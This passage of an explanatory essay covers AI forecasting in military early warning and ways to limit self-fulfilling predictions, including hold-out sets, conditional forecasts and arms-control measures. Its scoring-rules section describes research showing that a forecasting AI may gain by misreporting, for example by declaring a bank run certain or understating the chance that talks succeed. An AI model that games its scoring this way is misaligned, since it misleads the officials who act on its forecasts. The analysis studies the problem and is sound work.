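AI may also shorten the time between a prediction and a response. According to Schuler, Hegseth's strategy includes AI support from campaign planning through to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Officials caught the mistake about the ship while boarding teams were still getting ready. If software had drafted the report, proposed the interception and assigned the aircraft within minutes, they would have had less time to catch it.

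### How AI could make warning safer

AI could also prevent false alarms. In the earlier example of a warning system that made a million checks, 99 of its alarms were real and 9,999 were false. If an AI filter removed 90 per cent of the false alarms and 5 per cent of the real ones, about 94 real alarms and 1,000 false ones would remain. The chance that any one alarm is real would rise from 1 per cent to almost 9 per cent, but the system would miss about five more attacks out of every hundred.

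A filter of this kind might have helped in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missiles. If trained on enough examples of reflected sunlight, the filter might have recognised the pattern before the alarm reached the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov. Petrov judged the alarm to be false partly because he reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. A filter trained only on satellite images could not have made that judgement about intent.

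AI could also give officials more time by detecting unusual activity earlier or by finding an innocent explanation for it. During a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analytic tools reportedly helped clarify activity at Pakistani military bases, reducing the risk that someone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations. This is the most encouraging real case, but it is hard to know whether anyone would have made that mistake without the tools.

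Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler suggest that AI's "detached and unemotional analysis" could help leaders understand an adversary's point of view and see more room for restraint. In a security dilemma, a leader who asked a model how a planned alert would look to the other side might choose a less threatening precaution. The value of the answer would depend on whether the model represented that particular adversary or, as in some of the simulated crises, behaved much the same whatever role it played.

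People may also become more careful because they distrust the technology. In a 2024 wargame about Taiwan, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, players delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Such a delay gives officials a chance to discover that a warning is false, as they did with the Chinese ship, but it could leave forces exposed if an attack is really coming.

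## Ways to build and use warning systems that do not feed the threat

A forecast feeds a threat in steps: people collect data, a model turns the data into a forecast, analysts interpret it, officials respond, and the people or states concerned react. Safeguards exist for each step, but many come from medicine and machine learning, where cases number in the thousands, and some do not work for warnings of attack.

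Some warning systems hardly need safeguards. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on performative prediction and suggests first rating a system on how strongly its predictions change what they describe and how serious the results would be. The burglary forecasts that officers in Plainfield ignored would rate low on both. A forecast of nuclear attack would rate high for seriousness, but nobody has measured how strongly such forecasts influence an adversary.

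### Data that the forecast does not steer

Measurement feedback begins when a forecast determines where people look, so one remedy is to keep some data collection random. In the example of the two districts where patrols find 11 and 10 crimes per 100 visits, the police could choose the district by coin toss for a tenth of their patrols and train the model only on what those patrols find. The crimes they found would be in a ratio of about 11 to 10, wherever the other patrols went. The urn correction is meant to achieve the same result by reweighting finds afterwards.

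Learning from random patrols is slow, because showing reliably that the first district has more crime would take about 15,000 random visits to each district, or about 300,000 patrols in all if only a tenth are random. Victim surveys, like the one in Bogotá, are another source of data, and they do not depend on where officers go.

The KGB could have used a similar method for its indicators. Officers in London could have counted the cars outside the same ministries on randomly chosen dates for a year or two, so that headquarters knew what was normal before it asked for reports of anything unusual. Reports could also have named their original source, so that a newspaper story forwarded by five stations counted once. If the 2026 report about the Chinese ship had named its source, commanders would have known that a chatbot had produced the claim. In intelligence work, however, naming a source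 can expose an agent.

Analysts also need a record of what their own side has done. Mohler and colleagues wanted to add patrol times to their crime model for this reason. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found the same gap in American intelligence on the 1983 war scare. Many officials told the board that they could not match secret American military activity with Soviet activity that might have been a response. The FBI had noticed that some double agents were passing on American material that could suggest plans for a pre-emptive attack. An analyst who did not know this might have mistaken the Soviet reaction for unprovoked hostility. A dated log of exercises, flights and deceptions would help, but more people would have to know about secret operations.

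### Random hold-outs

Evenly collected data can still mislead if the model has changed how people behave. Officials can address this with a hold-out set, a randomly chosen group whom they treat as if the model did not exist. Comparing this group with everyone else shows the effects of using the model, and developers can retrain the model on the group's records, which those effects have not distorted.

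*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases. A developer who retrained the score on all the records would see fewer cases among these women and conclude that their warning signs mattered less than they do. Doctors using the new score could then leave similar women untreated. Under the paper's proposal, a random group of women would receive ordinary care without a score, and developers would train the next version only on their records.

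Retraining until the score is stable would not solve this problem. Suppose a patient's risk is 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. The score might settle at 30 per cent, where doctors give half the treatment and the real risk is also 30 per cent. The score would then be accurate, but the patient would get too little treatment.

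The women in the hold-out set are worse off, because doctors without the score are worse at deciding who needs aspirin. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives spread inaccurate scores over the whole population. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the total harm from their method can be kept from growing faster than the population to the power of two-thirds. If the population is eight times larger, the total harm is about four times larger, so the harm per person halves. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that cover many people.

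A hold-out must also be large enough. Suppose that 60 per cent of people have some outcome without the model and 66 per cent have it when the model is in use. The usual formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.85 reflects two conventions: a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect that does not exist (the significance level) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does (the power). With rates of 0.60 and 0.66, each group needs about 1,000 cases. If the model raised the rate only to 63 per cent, each would need about 4,100.

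Lenders can easily reach such numbers. Karlan and Zinman's experiment alone covered 4,348 loans. Chicago's first heat list had only 426 names, so even a random hold-out would have revealed only large effects. Later versions scored almost 400,000 people and could have supported a proper test. In Los Angeles, the days when officers did not see the algorithm's map served as a hold-out, so its accuracy there is better established than that of most such systems.

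Wars and international crises, especially nuclear ones, are too rare to provide much data. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, report that most collections of conflict data contain only a few dozen data points, whereas a good general model would ideally draw on tens of thousands of events. With 30 cases in each group, a study could reliably detect a rise from 60 per cent only if the figure reached about 90 per cent.

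A government could run a more modest experiment by randomly choosing which of its analysts see a model's forecast. Comparing the two groups' assessments would show whether the forecast makes analysts more alarmed, and each exercise could supply dozens of cases. The experiment would not show how an adversary reacts.

### Detecting feedback in a stream of data

Organisations that make thousands of predictions a day can look for feedback while the system runs. A self-fulfilling forecast can make the error rate fall, so monitoring that rate is not enough. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) reports that a standard monitor, which raises an alarm when errors increase, missed the feedback in every scenario tested. Another monitor, which tracks changes in the cases themselves, often detected a change but could not establish whether the predictions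 had caused it.

A method called CheckerBoard replaces some of a model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. It divides cases into groups by a feature such as income, labels the groups alternately "yes" and "no" regardless of the facts, and swaps the labels after a set number of cases. If a kind of case becomes more common under one label and stops doing so after the swap, the label is probably the cause. A lender could use this method to find out whether approving one type of applicant attracts more applicants of that type.

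The method requires deliberate mistakes, so it cannot be used where a wrong label does serious harm. No government would issue scheduled false attack warnings to test for feedback. The method also failed on a set of credit card records in which only 0.17 per cent of transactions were fraudulent, and attacks are rarer than that. When there was no feedback, it still reported some in up to 20 per cent of runs. All the tests used simulated feedback, some of it added to real records. The method has to run before the model and the population settle into a stable state, because after that there is no further change to detect.

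CheckerBoard would not distinguish behavioural feedback from measurement feedback. Police who used it on city squares would still need another source, such as a victim survey, to tell which kind they had found.

### Forecasts that name the response

If a government will attack its neighbour only when the neighbour is unprepared, any unconditional public forecast about war will prove wrong, because the neighbour will act on it. A forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting that the government will attack if the neighbour does not prepare and will not attack if it does. Both predictions stay correct whatever the neighbour chooses.

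*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) analyses conditional forecasts. In one example, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing, so few cases follow and the forecast turns out wrong. Forecasting the number of cases both with and without distancing avoids this problem. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several levels of emissions.

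The method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it names. Boeken and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists, for someone who knows which things influence which but not how strongly. Before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Zelensky complained that the American warnings themselves were causing panic and hurting the economy, so the warnings would not have met the condition if they had named only military preparations. A full forecast would also have covered what would happen if Washington kept its intelligence private.

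In November 1983, General Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of American air forces in Europe. He needed a conditional forecast of what Soviet commanders would probably do if he raised readiness and what they would do if he waited. A single probability of Soviet attack would not have answered his question. The fictional Starfire system made its worst error because it lacked a conditional forecast. It had no estimate of how often China would mobilise out of fear after an American alert.

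Good conditional forecasts are hard to learn from history, because governments usually mobilise when danger is already high. Suppose there are 50 grave crises, 40 per cent of which lead to war, and 50 mild ones, 10 per cent of which do. Mobilisation has no effect on the risk of war, but governments mobilise in 40 of the grave crises and 10 of the mild ones. War then follows 34 per cent of mobilisations and 16 per cent of crises without mobilisation. A model trained on these records would wrongly estimate that mobilising roughly doubles the risk.

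### When rewarding accuracy rewards the wrong forecast

Organisations often judge forecasters by a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error is proper as long as forecasts do not affect outcomes.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show how it breaks down when they do. In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers react, and the real probability becomes

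p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent all come true exactly. Working out the squared error shows which forecast pays best.

| Published forecast | Real chance of a run | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI that chose forecasts only by their score would announce that a run was certain. That forecast would be slightly wrong, but it would have the lowest error because announcing it makes a run very likely, and so easy to predict. Among the three accurate forecasts, the score gives no reason to choose the one that leaves the bank safe over the one that probably ruins it.

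Other scoring rules have the same problem as squared error. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper rule (one under which only honest reports get the best score) can reward an inaccurate forecast in some situation, even when people react only weakly to forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, they could design rules that keep the highest-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired, if the forecaster's influence is limited. With more than two possible outcomes, no rule can do this in general.

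This can matter even when a model was not built to seek influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out that selection could have the same effect as design, for instance if competition favours the models with the best records.

Conditional forecasts do not remove the incentive to misreport. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm that can be recast as a security crisis. Suppose a rival will stand down with a probability of 50 per cent if the government opens talks and 25 per cent if it mobilises. An honest forecaster reports both figures, the government opens talks, and the expected squared error is 0.25. A dishonest forecaster reports the true figure for mobilising but claims that talks have only a 20 per cent chance of success. The government mobilises, and the expected error falls to 0.19, because an event with a 25 per cent chance is easier to predict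 than one with a 50 per cent chance. The false figure for talks is never tested because the talks never take place.

One solution is to reward the forecaster mainly for the result the government wants. Boeken and colleagues show that the government can safely add a bonus for accuracy if the bonus is too small to outweigh the difference in value between the best action and any other. In the example, talks are better by 25 percentage points, so the bonus must be worth less than that. The government must then put a value on every outcome, which is hard to do for a crisis, though easy for a loan.

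Another option is to score forecasters only on the gap between their forecast and the average outcome, ignoring how unpredictable the event was. The honest and dishonest forecasters in the example would then both score zero, so lying would gain nothing. But measuring the gap requires repeated outcomes under the same action, which lenders have but governments in a crisis do not.

Hudson instead has two forecasters compete, with each scored on how far it beats the other. If talks have a 50 per cent chance of success but both forecasters put it at 20 per cent, the government mobilises and they tie. Either forecaster can do better by giving the true figure. A government that acts on the most hopeful forecast for each option will then open talks, and the honest forecaster will have a lower expected error than its rival, 0.25 against 0.34. The basic proof assumes that both forecasters know the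 true probabilities. Two copies of one language model would provide little real competition because they may share the same mistakes. The experiments so far used only a toy environment.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also proposes audits, such as a legal demand for the documents behind a suspicious economic figure. An intelligence service could audit its stations similarly. An inspector who asked the KGB's London officers what they really believed would have learned that none of them expected an attack.

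### Keeping several explanations open

Even with an honest forecast, analysts must decide why a rival is behaving strangely. In 1984, American analysts settled on one explanation of the Soviet war scare, that it was mostly propaganda. The Board proposed a "comparative risk assessment" for questions that could affect the country's survival. Analysts would set out each serious explanation and rate both how likely it was to be true and how dangerous it would be for the United States to reject it wrongly.

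It suggested three explanations for the Soviet behaviour but gave no figures. The figures below are invented, and danger is measured on a scale where 1 is a minor diplomatic setback.

| Explanation | Probability | Danger if wrongly rejected | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda against American weapons | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| A Kremlin power struggle | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Real fear of an American attack | 20% | 20 | 4.0 |

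Real fear is the least likely explanation, but it deserves the most attention. Its probability would have to fall below 3 per cent before the power struggle mattered more. Its danger figure is large because a government that dismissed a real fear might hold provocative exercises or move forces in ways that set off Soviet warnings. A government that wrongly believed in the fear would probably just be more careful than necessary.

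If commanders had received such an assessment before Able Archer in 1983, Perroots could have based his advice to wait on it instead of on instinct. The procedure leaves more work to the officials who read the estimates, since they get a set of possibilities instead of a conclusion. The Board also worried that the procedure might produce bland documents in which nobody could tell what the analysts thought. It wanted estimates to list the future events that would change their conclusions, so that analysts would notice when an early judgement no longer fit the evidence.

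The same arithmetic can make a threat worse when the explanation being weighed is that an attack is coming. A KGB officer could have given an American first strike a probability of 1 per cent and a danger of 1,000, and concluded that it outweighed everything else, which would have justified RYAN. Analysts therefore need to weigh the danger of wrongly rejecting an explanation against the danger of wrongly acting on it, which depends on the response.

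### Choosing a response

Dennis Phua's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a short commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, proposes four questions to ask before acting on an AI-supported warning. Can others see the response? Can the government reverse it if later information changes the assessment? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it narrow future options before officials understand what is happening? Phua argues that even a reliable system with responsible operators can create pressure for visible action before anyone knows what a warning means.

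The questions separate responses that may look equally cautious to the government taking them.

| Response | Visible? | Reversible? | Committing? | Narrowing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a report to its source | No | Yes | No | No |
| Raising air force readiness, as Minter considered in 1983 | Yes | Yes, but the rival may already have reacted | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Publishing intelligence, as the United States did in 2021–22 | Yes | No | Somewhat | Somewhat |
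| Boarding the Chinese ship in 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

By this reasoning, officials should have traced the report about the ship before they sent up aircraft, not when the boarding was about to start. The same questions apply to the police. Robert McDaniel's neighbours could see the Chicago commander visit him, and McDaniel says this put him in danger. The commander could have given him the same warning and offer of help away from his home.

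Keeping a forecast quiet limits who can react to it. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, argues that a published forecast becomes self-fulfilling only if it is common knowledge, so that people see it, expect others to act on it and adjust their own behaviour. Unlike a classified estimate, a public market price for the chance of war could have this effect. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding errors, and publicity may defeat a threat that depends on surprise.

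Answering the four questions is not enough to rank the responses. A visible deployment that commits the defender may be what deters an aggressor, and Phua accepts that delay is sometimes too dangerous.

### The risk of surprise

The main objection to this caution is that it makes a successful surprise attack more likely. Balakrishnan and colleagues begin from the attacks of 11 September 2001, when missed warning signs led to thousands of deaths, and argue that the purpose of warning is to give governments as much time as possible to act. Israel suffered from this kind of caution in 1973, when it hesitated to mobilise.

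Whether to wait depends on how likely each explanation is and what each mistake would cost. The following figures are again invented.

| What the rival is doing | Probability | Cost of raising the alert | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing to attack | 2% | 100 | 300 |
| Reacting out of fear | 30% | 40 | 2 |
| Routine activity | 68% | 1 | 0 |

Raising the alert has an expected loss of 14.7, compared with 6.6 for waiting, so the government should wait. If the probability of a planned attack rose above about 6 per cent while the probability of fear stayed the same, it should raise the alert. The objection is therefore right for some crises, and a rule that always favours restraint would be unsafe.

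A government can make waiting less dangerous. If its forces could survive a first strike well enough to halve the loss from a surprise attack, from 300 to 150, waiting would remain the better choice until the probability of attack reached about 24 per cent. This is Schelling's argument for forces that can survive an attack. Better sensors also help. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software in 2024 to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude, and that AI could also detect when a warning comes from a faulty sensor. Ruling out a false alarm does not reduce a government's ability to respond to a real one.

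### Agreements between states

Many precautions alarm a rival because the rival cannot tell what they are for. States have tried to share that information through agreements, but those between Washington and Moscow are weaker in late 2026 than a decade earlier.

The Board urged the United States to review how it managed military exercises. By the time it reported, in 1990, the superpowers had already agreed to give each other at least 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise a year involving heavy bombers. In Europe, the Vienna Document requires 42 days' notice of exercises with 9,000 troops or more. Neither rule would have covered Able Archer, in which headquarters staff practised procedures. States can also give false notice. Russia said the forces it sent to Belarus in early 2022 were taking part in an exercise, then used them to invade Ukraine. Before the invasion, Ukraine invoked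 the Vienna Document to demand an explanation of the build-up, and Russia's failure to answer was itself useful evidence. Russia has largely stopped exchanging information under the document since then.

Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow tell each other at least 24 hours before they test a long-range ballistic missile. Russia said it would keep giving this notice when it suspended its part in New START in 2023. New START was the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The notices have lasted longer than the treaty's inspections and wider exchange of data, which stopped well before it expired in February 2026. Notice helps only if it reaches the right people. In 1995, Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar operators, who reported a possible attack.

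A hotline lets leaders ask about an ambiguous act before they respond to it. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In May 2025, senior Indian and Pakistani officers used theirs to arrange a ceasefire. A hotline costs little, but it works only if the other side answers. China declined a call from the American defense secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A call to Beijing about the Chinese ship might have led to an agreed inspection like that of the *Yinhe*, though it would also have warned the crew if the suspected cargo had been aboard.

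Sharing early-warning data would let each side check its own alarms. At the end of 1999, American and Russian officers sat together in Colorado to watch for false warnings caused by the year-2000 computer bug. The two governments agreed in 2000 to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. In September 1983, when sunlight set off a false missile alarm in the Soviet satellite system, such a centre might have helped by showing that American sensors had detected no launch. But a government might not believe data from a country it suspects, and a real attacker would have a strong reason to falsify the data.

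States have also promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022, and the United States and China made their own statement in 2024. Russia joined neither. The 2022 promise is broader because it covers actions critical to "informing" a decision on nuclear use as well as those that carry it out. Applied strictly, it would require human involvement in preparing a warning, not just in deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

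That wording matters more as militaries adopt AI for early warning. Agahi reports that American systems still depend on human operators to interpret sensor data. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither promise provides for inspection. Counting missiles from a satellite is far easier than checking how much of a rival's warning a machine has prepared.
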